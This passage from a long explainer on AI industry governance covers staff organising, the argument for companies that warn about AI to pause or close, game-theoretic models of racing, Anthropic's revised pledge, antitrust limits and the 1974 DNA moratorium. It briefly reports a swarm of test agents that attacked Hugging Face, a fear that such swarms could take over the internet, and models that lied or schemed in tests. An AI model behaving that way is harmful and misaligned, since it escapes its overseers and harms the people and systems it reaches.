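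The signatories had no union and never went on strike. They won because Google depended on engineers who could easily find other jobs, and because the letter embarrassed the company. The contract was also reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, while Google's parent company took in more than $100 billion a year. A frontier AI company would lose far more if it stopped training new models, so staff who demand that would probably meet much stronger resistance.

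After the victory, other contractors, including Palantir, continued the project, as one would expect from the replaceability argument. But the employees had also asked Google to keep out of warfare, and their campaign restrained the company for some years.

Google became less tolerant of protest. In late 2019 it dismissed several activist employees, saying they had broken its data-security rules. Officials at the labour board later alleged that some of the dismissals were illegal. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Clarissa Redwine, a tech worker and co-author of a book on the movement, told Smith in an interview for Truthout that some of them had only been watching. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it fired took part in the disruption.

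In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Employees had won a policy that the company could change whenever it liked, and by then fewer of them could safely object.

According to Smith, tech workers responded to the companies' crackdown by abandoning open letters and forming unions. Redwine explains that they needed the support of a majority of their colleagues, so they campaigned on economic demands instead of military contracts. Alexander's informal groups would avoid this problem because they would not seek a majority, but they would lack a recognised union's power to make the company bargain.

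### Pressure from outside

Critics outside a company can inform its employees and make objecting less lonely. In December 2026 Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that public criticism of AI companies had achieved a lot for the modest effort people had put into it. He credited this to the companies' fear of losing staff and to the many employees who want to do the right thing. After describing what he disliked in Anthropic's leaked draft bill, he asked the company's employees to say internally that it was a bad proposal.

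An employee can take an outsider's analysis to the policy team without leaking anything. If she later threatens to leave, her managers will already know that the public is paying attention. But this works best where many employees care about safety. Anthropic supplied nearly half of the early signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter, while far fewer came from Google, a much larger company. A journalist who embarrasses Anthropic can therefore expect more help from staff than he would get at Google, so Wiblin's method may put the most pressure on the companies already most concerned about safety.

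Some protesters go further. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, people demonstrated against the company in several places. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* describes a fast by Elliot Callender, whom a second protester had just joined. Callender wanted Anthropic to give up recursive self-improvement, spend all its money on lobbying for a treaty between two countries, and warn its users directly about its product. He said that having to fast for 40 days or more would be "bad press" for the company, and he planned to protest at OpenAI next.

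A hunger strike can show that somebody is sincere, but it adds no evidence about AI, and an equally sincere person could fast for the opposite cause. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's offices for about a month in September 2025, and the company went on building frontier models. Callender's demands would end most of Anthropic's business, so the company was very unlikely to meet them. The protest may have more effect on employees who walk past it every day, especially if they already have doubts. Those employees could press for something smaller that managers might accept, such as a clearer warning to users.

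### Objections to organised staff

The staff of AI companies are unelected and mostly well paid, many own shares, and their interests can differ sharply from the public's. For example, the OpenAI employees who campaigned to reinstate Altman overruled a board that had a formal duty to humanity. They were about to get the chance to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Many may have sincerely thought the board had blundered, but they also stood to lose a great deal of money if the company collapsed.

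Staff have no mandate from voters, which is a good reason to be suspicious when they want to settle public questions themselves, such as which countries may buy a model. It is a weaker objection to a strike meant to make a company keep its promises or let inspectors in, because the public can then learn more and decide for itself. Executives have no mandate from voters either, and they make these decisions when staff do nothing.

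Organising could also drive out the people who care most about safety. A company that expects safety researchers to strike may hire fewer of them or keep them away from sensitive projects. JS Tan, Redwine's co-author, says that when Musk took over Twitter, he targeted the teams responsible for human rights and AI ethics, where he expected to find the workers most in favour of a union. An AI company could do the same without slowing down much in the short run, because its safety staff do not train the next model.

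Safety researchers are therefore in a poor position to organise alone. They often have the strongest reasons to object, but colleagues who work on capabilities have more power to slow the company down. A group that included both would be harder to purge. It would also need demands that both accept, so Alexander's suggestion of starting with the automation of researchers' own jobs is shrewd. Safety-minded people have been leaving OpenAI for years without a union, so staying unorganised has not kept them there either.

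The third difficulty is time. Alexander thinks self-improving AI could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and that they may never have this much leverage again. Preparation can also weaken a strike. Tech workers at The New York Times walked out for about a week around the 2024 presidential election, but managers had asked them months earlier to prepare the website for heavy traffic. It largely stayed up without them, and Redwine considers the strike essentially a failure. An AI company whose models can run experiments would be even better prepared. Anthropic has said Claude writes about 90% of its own code, according to Tom's Hardware. Writing code is only part of research, and someone still has to decide what to build, but each task a model takes over makes the company less dependent on its staff.

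If Alexander's forecast is even roughly right, employees who mean to organise should start soon and ask for commitments that will still bind the company when it no longer needs its employees. Google's staff won a promise that only Google could enforce. Researchers at a frontier company could instead press it to sign a contract giving outside evaluators the right to publish their findings, or to support a law requiring such a contract.

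## Whether a company that warns should stop building

Employees can press a company to slow down, but its executives decide whether it trains another model. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that people could lose control of advanced AI, and both are trying to make AI more advanced. Their defence runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not any one company takes part.
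2. People who take the danger seriously will build it more safely than people who don't.
3. A company can influence the industry's rules and habits only if its models are among the best.
4. A company that warns about AI should therefore keep building it.

Sam Altman made a version of this argument in 2015, before OpenAI existed, in an email to Elon Musk that later came out in a lawsuit. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 added an argument about research. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that they thought a company could not lead on safety without building advanced models.

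### Whether someone else would build it anyway

If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would keep building AI. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. One leading company's decision to stop might therefore delay a new capability by only a few months.

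By the same estimate, the American companies could cause a much longer delay by stopping together. Chinese developers might need up to a year to match today's best models, and longer to surpass them, because they would then have nobody ahead to copy. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* that Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026, thinks the company's progress may already be speeding up Chinese AI through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

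The premise therefore holds for each company individually but is much less certain for all of them together. A company that relies on it has a strong reason to try to get the others to stop, because its entire justification for continuing to build is that they won't.

### Whether a careful competitor makes the race safer

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic set out to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. This is the right test, and passing it is harder than building safer models than OpenAI does, because a new competitor may also make every developer hurry.

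Suppose a careless company would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it reached superintelligence first, and a careful one a 10% chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 30% to 20%. But if its entry leaves everyone less time for testing, and so adds ten percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk goes back up to 30%.

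Careful newcomers have joined this race several times. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders wanted a company that put safety first, and Musk started xAI in 2023, promising a safer kind of AI. Each gave the existing companies another reason to move quickly, though nobody can say how much slower AI would have developed without them.

Amodei replies that good practices spread too, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long criticism of the company, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices.

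But Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages other companies both to copy its precautions and to race towards superintelligence. He considers the precautions badly inadequate, so he thinks they don't make up for the race. A careful company may also make building AI look respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira as saying that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

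Nobody has measured these effects against each other. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. To defend that pace as a way of reducing risk, the company needs evidence that its precautions are spreading faster than its capabilities.

### Whether influence requires being in front

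Governments listen to the companies with the best models, and those companies can study dangers that first appear in their models. These are good reasons to stay close to the frontier, but weaker reasons to lead. In a footnote, Amodei says that the Race to the Top still works for a company that is not the leader, though less powerfully. METR has investigated both OpenAI and Anthropic without a frontier model of its own.

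A company could choose to train a stronger model only after a rival had released one like it. It would lose customers and probably some of its best researchers, but it would still have strong models to study and would give its rivals less reason to hurry. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic once had a strategy much like this of staying near the frontier without accelerating it.

### Two kinds of race

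Whether a company should stop also depends on how its rivals would respond. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose to pause or to race. Each cell in the tables below shows how good the outcome is for A, then for B. The numbers are only illustrations.

Game theorists call this first situation an assurance game:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

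If A expects B to pause, A also prefers to pause, because 4 is better than 3. If A expects B to race, A prefers to race, because 2 is better than 0. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will pause. Pausing is worth 4p to A on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. A should pause if p is above two-thirds. If B pledges to pause whenever A does, and lets inspectors check, A's estimate might rise from a half to nine-tenths, and A would stop racing without being forced.

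In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would most like to race while the other pauses:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does better by racing whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they paused. Pledges don't help, because each company would want to break its pledge as soon as the other had stopped. A government could change this through enforcement, for example by taking 2 points from any company that raced. If B paused, A would then get 2 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B raced, A would get −1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A would therefore pause in either case.

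Companies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sometimes cooperate without government enforcement, because a company that cheats this year can expect the others to cheat next year. But the threat of retaliation does little to deter a company that expects recursive self-improvement to give it a permanent lead.

Two companies could be in either game, depending on what they believe. A company that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone gains little by continuing to race after its rival stops. Either greed or good intentions could turn this into a prisoner's dilemma. A well-meaning company that believes only it is fit to build superintelligence will most want its rivals to stop while it carries on.

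Altman told a staff meeting in September 2026 that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards, according to Isaac and Conger in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. A company in an assurance game would say this, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma that hoped to get its rivals to stop. Actions that set a company back are better evidence of which game it is in.

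A pledge to pause if others do is also hard to carry out. Irving points out that a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really going to pause, and companies seldom act on such evidence. He suggests that one company pause first, on terms that suit its own teams, and start again if nobody follows. In the assurance game, the first company gets 0 instead of 2 while it waits and 4 if its rival joins it, so pausing first is a reasonable gamble if the wait is short.

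### Closing the company and saying why

Some critics want a leading company to go much further and shut down. Their argument has three premises:

1. Governments and the public discount a warning from a company that is still selling the dangerous product.
2. They could hardly discount it from a company that gave up an enormous business because of the danger.
3. A company that closes also stops adding to the danger itself.

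If these are true, a company that believes its own warnings has a strong reason to close and explain why.

The argument for shutting down works best for OpenAI or Anthropic. If a small, unprofitable company closed and cited the risk of extinction as the reason, most people would assume it had run out of money. They would find that harder to believe of Anthropic, whose market value was around $1.3 trillion in late November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

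But if the company closed, rivals could hire its researchers and rent its data centres, and might end up moving faster than before. The company's safety research would also end. Defenders of closing reply that the company could first spend all its remaining money on safety research and on getting other companies and governments to cooperate. Much of that research can use existing models. This is a good reply, but it supports a different plan, in which the company stays open but stops training stronger models. It could then sell its existing models, pay its researchers and keep its chips from rivals, at least until customers left for better models.

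A company that closed also could not reopen if governments ignored the closure, whereas a company that had paused could resume. Closing therefore makes most sense for a company that has concluded it should never resume. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that if safety proved essentially unsolvable, its role would be to supply the evidence and sound the alarm. Amodei repeated in November 2026 that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A promise like that is much more useful if outsiders know in advance what evidence would trigger it.

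### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic once made a promise that amounted to a unilateral stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels of danger, loosely based on those that biology laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic would pause training if its models were about to reach a new level before it had the right safeguards. The pledge did not depend on what OpenAI or Google did.

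Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, removed that pledge. *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns, Cites Existential Threat*, a hostile blog post that relays Axios's reporting, quotes the new clause, under which Anthropic will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

This condition will seldom hold if American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use for safety research when it matters, which would also make the fallback plan in *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) less likely to work. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would let both keep building when the race between them was closest.

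The change is reasonable to defend, because a company that pauses alone while level with its rivals may lose its influence without slowing AI development much, and it is better to drop a promise openly than to break it later. But the old pledge gave rivals some reason to believe that Anthropic would stop even at a loss, and in an assurance game such beliefs make it safe for others to stop. Anthropic could have kept most of that benefit by promising to pause whenever OpenAI and Google did and to let inspectors verify that it had.

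### The pauses of August and September 2026

After that summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations. In August OpenAI also stopped using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, to train models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that this pause lasted two weeks, while the company strengthened its research environments and monitoring, and that its largest planned training run stayed on hold. That run began on August 28. At the end of the month, Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

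OpenAI stopped again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, says the halt came "at a real competitive cost". Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the company dropped plans to release the successor to its Astra model after the successor did worse in safety tests.

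These pauses are evidence that a company can stop for a few weeks without dropping out of the race. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a danger that has not yet materialised. OpenAI's August pause was similar to an airline grounding its planes after a crash, intending to fix them and fly again.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for something broader. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could misbehave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

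1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

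Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also said that pacing does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but laws, inspection methods and treaties take years to prepare, and governments could have started on them in 2023 without stronger models.

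Altman promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the essay but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a product would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in a test.

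Governments were less welcoming. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that China called it a "Cold War playbook". China had some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also backed restrictions on advanced chips for China, so his plan would have slowed the race while keeping China behind.

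### What the companies had done by early December

Both companies had given evaluators access. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and OpenAI ran its pilot with METR and Redwood. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September, calls for similar steps. Amodei describes the evaluators' role as checking and reporting, which would still let a company go ahead if it dislikes their conclusions.

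In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic would also delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. No particular incident prompted the delay, and he said it would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. Scripps News reports that Anthropic was moving technical staff to safety and security work, and that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

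This is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the September essay, because it sets the company back. But six weeks is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped in September to have for work on alignment.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published previously secret figures for how well the company's models predict the next piece of text in a test set. The measure is called perplexity, and lower numbers mean better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, GPT-4 at 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

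Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can monitor their models better. He did not propose a figure, and he admits that perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure. Companies test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and perplexity misses improvements after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years.

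By then both chief executives were asking for binding limits of some kind. Altman and Brockman wanted companies to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new capability threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Amodei's second essay proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. These positions are close enough for the companies to negotiate, but Exame noted that Pachocki's post announced no agreement between companies.

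### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a team that built its research infrastructure. He left around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published in late November, Zarkesh (2026) says he still believes that the company attracts altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world.

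He argues that their altruism distorts their judgement. People who think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead", which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make the company fall behind. In his account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier, and eventually came to see pushing forward as desirable.

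The belief also affects how Anthropic's staff see other companies. Zarkesh argued that the better they think of those companies, the less they can defend Anthropic's speed as a safety measure, according to Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*. Anthropic has to stay ahead of OpenAI if OpenAI is reckless, but should be talking to it if OpenAI would stop in return for a similar promise. Zarkesh's argument explains how well-meaning people could turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma by misjudging each other.

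In EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), the researcher called OpenAI's publication of its training figures "a true olive branch" and urged Amodei and Altman to speak to each other directly. He thought Amodei had referred to the disclosure dismissively, and argued that Anthropic can hardly set an example for companies it has alienated.

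Zarkesh's account of the internal bar is first-hand, but outsiders cannot check it without examples of decisions he thinks were wrong. He changed his mind about OpenAI after talking to people at other companies, who have biases of their own. Faisal reports that Anthropic declined to comment. The closest thing to a reply is Amodei's claim, in his second essay, that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Both men could be right, since a company can make real sacrifices and still refuse those that would lose it first place. Zarkesh himself gives Anthropic credit for delaying its next model.

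### Shareholders and antitrust law

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on November 19. It can now better afford to pause, but it also has new owners who want a return. Because it is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They could probably defend a safety pause in court. But only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so the public cannot use this law to make the company pause.

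Investors who don't sue can still put pressure on a company by selling their shares. Anthropic's share price rose almost 16% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not panic. They might react very differently to a year-long delay.

A stock market listing can also make a pledge firmer. If a company tells investors that it will not start a training run before January and then secretly starts one, it risks a securities fraud case. A general promise to put safety first carries much less risk, because courts usually treat such language as too vague for investors to rely on.

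Antitrust law makes joint pauses harder. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to hold back better products could violate it even if the purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court said that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

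Even a public offer to pause if a rival does could raise antitrust concerns. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal that the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. A safety pledge would look much better than an attempt to raise prices, but lawyers would still worry about it.

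Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In the meantime, companies can take legally safer steps, such as publishing their measurements, sharing safety methods, asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, and lobbying together for a law that limits them all. A company can also pause on its own without breaking antitrust law, so that law does not excuse a company that tries none of these steps.

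A good reason to keep the companies from settling the matter among themselves is that an agreement among the leaders could protect their lead from newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. If a government set the limit, it could at least consult the people the leaders would rather leave out.

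### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have stopped a promising line of research by agreement before. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape and spread, he postponed the experiment.

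In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to join them in postponing certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with containment matched to its estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

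The signatories stopped first and invited others to follow, much as Irving suggests. They were probably in something like an assurance game. A biologist who waited lost little as long as others waited too, and one who kept experimenting could not have published the results without admitting it.

AI companies are in a harder position than the biologists were in 1974. Few laboratories could do the experiments then, and most depended on public grants that a funder could withdraw. Few companies train frontier models today either, but they pay for their own research, keep much of it secret and have many rivals close behind. The biologists also had little money at stake, since Genentech, which turned the technique into a business, was not founded until 1976. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and a meeting was already planned to decide what came next.

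Even so, agreement was difficult. James Watson, who had signed the letter, opposed restrictions at Asilomar. Lawyers at the meeting helped focus the discussion by explaining that researchers might be liable if someone got hurt. Critics complained that scientists had settled a public question mostly among themselves. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard for several months while a panel of residents examined it.

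The moratorium can be defended even though the accidents that Berg's group feared never happened and the authorities later relaxed the rules. It delayed a few experiments by a few months, at a time when nobody knew whether they were safe.

Berg's group asked colleagues to defer particular experiments, and the rest of molecular biology carried on. AI companies could defer something equally narrow, such as models whose reasoning people cannot monitor, or the use of new models to design their successors. OpenAI's proposed limit is close to the first, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step towards the second. If both companies deferred the same thing and let METR check, they would come closer to what the biologists did in 1974 than they have with their separate pauses.

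## Whether people who warn and keep building can be believed

A reader can dismiss Evan Hubinger's warning by saying that he doesn't believe it, that he believes it but is a hypocrite for staying at Anthropic, or that he is wrong about AI. Critics often move from one of these claims to another, for example by pointing out that he still has his job and concluding that there is nothing to fear.

Suppose a contractor tells the residents of a tower block that the cladding he is fitting could catch fire, then keeps fitting it. He may well be a hypocrite, but that doesn't affect whether the cladding is flammable, which only a fire test can show. Carrying on is some evidence that he doesn't believe his own warning, since most people who believed it would stop. But he may believe it and carry on because he needs the wages, or because he thinks his replacement would use something worse.

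Suppose a man warns residents that their building's cladding is dangerous, and they later learn that he invented the warning to sell them a sprinkler system. They can no longer rely on his warning, but his lie is not evidence that the cladding is safe.

An insider's honesty matters most when outsiders cannot check his claims. They can judge the published arguments about superintelligence for themselves, but they depend on Hubinger's word that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning it. He is also more believable here because the admission embarrasses his employer.

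The charge of hypocrisy can also fail. Hypocrites break a standard they apply to other people. Insiders who tell everyone else to stop building AI while they continue are therefore hypocrites. But insiders who think careful people should stay and work on safety, and who do so themselves, are consistent, even if they are mistaken about how much good they do.

### Cheap and costly signals

People cannot observe sincerity, so they infer it from what someone does. Economists call such an act a signal. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal is informative only if it is harder to send for people who lack the quality in question than for people who have it. A warning on X does not meet this condition, because a marketer can post one as easily as a worried researcher can.

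As an example with invented figures, suppose an observer thinks an insider is equally likely to be sincere or to be a marketer pretending to be afraid. Suppose also that 80% of sincere insiders and 60% of marketers warn the public. Out of 100 people of each kind, 80 sincere people and 60 marketers give a warning. The chance that someone who warns is sincere is therefore 80 out of 140, or 57%, only slightly above the observer's initial 50%.

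Suppose that 20% of sincere insiders make a costly sacrifice, but only 1% of marketers do. With 100 people in each group, 20 of the 21 who make one are sincere, so the observer's estimate rises to 95%.

| What the observer sees | Share of sincere people | Share of marketers | Chance that the person is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| A costly sacrifice | 20% | 1% | 95% |
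| No costly sacrifice | 80% | 99% | 45% |

On these figures, learning that an insider has sacrificed nothing only slightly lowers the probability that they are sincere, because most sincere people sacrifice nothing either. Keeping a job at Anthropic is therefore only weak evidence of insincerity. The probability that someone who does make a sacrifice is sincere depends heavily on how rarely marketers make one. If 10% of marketers did, perhaps hoping for a book deal, the estimate would be 67% instead of 95%.

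A sacrifice is also much stronger evidence that someone believes their warning about AI than that the warning is true. In 2011 some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping spent their savings on advertisements announcing that Judgment Day would come on May 21. They were obviously sincere, but the prediction was wrong.

Giving up shares is probably the clearest costly signal an AI insider can send. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) relays a report that Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, though his later pledge to donate his equity suggests he had kept some until then. Most people who were only pretending to be worried would be deterred from giving up shares or pledging to donate them, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has less use for the money. Robert O'Callahan gave up a job he enjoyed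 at Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, according to a post Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

Delaying a product is more ambiguous evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's share price rose when it announced its six-week delay, so investors may have seen the delay as a sign of good management. Companies also hold products back because they don't work or because they fear lawsuits. A delay is strong evidence of sincerity only if a company that didn't fear catastrophe would have refused to make it. The same test applies to support for regulation, and Anthropic's fight against the ban on state AI laws passes it more clearly than its support for SB 53 does.

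### Whether talk of doom is marketing

The philosopher Shannon Vallor and many journalists have argued that companies benefit from talk of extinction. One version of this charge is that the talk is meant to impress people, since investors will want to own part of a machine powerful enough to end the world. An early opinion piece in The Wire called doomsaying "great marketing." Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) applies the idea to reports of models that lied or schemed in tests. Public speakers such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari repeat these reports "like ghost stories around a campfire", and the companies get publicity they could not have bought.

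Other critics think the companies want to influence regulators. Olson, in *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself*, described the warnings of 2023 as partly an effort to avoid scrutiny, and an essay in Scientific American complained that the warnings drew regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Techdirt suspected that the companies wanted rules that would hand the industry to a few supposedly trustworthy firms. A company could have both aims, wanting light rules on discrimination and a licence that only the largest firms can afford.

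Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking, and decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the findings directly. He argues that AI companies do something radically different by flooding the public with possible future risks. The contrast is real, but it can also support the companies. The cigarette makers hid a danger because they knew it would put customers off, and a warning about extinction would probably put customers off too.

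Warnings about AI don't appear to win over the public. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. These people may be more worried about jobs than about extinction, so the polls don't show that warnings caused the hostility. Axios suggests that talk of danger helps companies raise money but hurts them with consumers, which is the most plausible version of the charge that the warnings are marketing.

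Sam Altman was worried before he had an AI company to promote. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* quotes him telling a conference that year that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". A sceptic can answer that he was already planning OpenAI by that summer, and that Elon Musk, who shared these fears, became one of its main backers. Nick Bostrom had less to gain when he made the case in a 2014 book. The companies therefore didn't invent the worry, but they could still be dishonest when they repeat it.

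Companies that wanted to spread fear should also be glad when their staff help spread it. Mowshowitz notes that when the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed AI insiders about extinction, most of those who spoke were former employees. He explains that current staff face cultural pressure not to discuss the subject and sometimes lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He considers this key evidence against the theory that the warnings are marketing. It is decent evidence, but companies often restrict what staff say even about products they want to sell, to control the message. Hubinger and Samuel Marks spoke openly and kept their jobs, so the pressure at Anthropic can't be absolute.

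Most other technology executives, with Musk the main exception, have played down the danger, which is stronger evidence that the warnings are not a sales tactic. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the New Yorker that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have also played down the danger. Their companies have made enormous sums from AI, so they would have good reason to encourage fear of extinction if it sold chips or cloud computing.

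Established firms may have less need for frightening warnings to attract investors. In its early years, OpenAI had to persuade investors to pay for something that did not exist, whereas Nvidia could show them its sales. Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, saying in late 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. This could mean that he had used the warnings as marketing and no longer needed them, or that he believed them but his investors and lawyers had begun to complain.

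Marketing is a poor explanation for why these people became afraid, though it better explains how their companies sometimes use that fear. A communications team can use a researcher's sincere worry in a fundraising pitch. When this happens, outsiders should be suspicious of what the pitch leaves out, such as the cheaper precautions the company decided against.

### Newport's complaint

The computer scientist Cal Newport offers a criticism that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on the possibility that AI could improve itself beyond human control. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagined Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. He called such publicity "doom trolling" and gave the companies a dilemma:

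1. If they believe that their products may cause widespread harm, the only moral response is to stop at once and use all their resources to stop everyone else.
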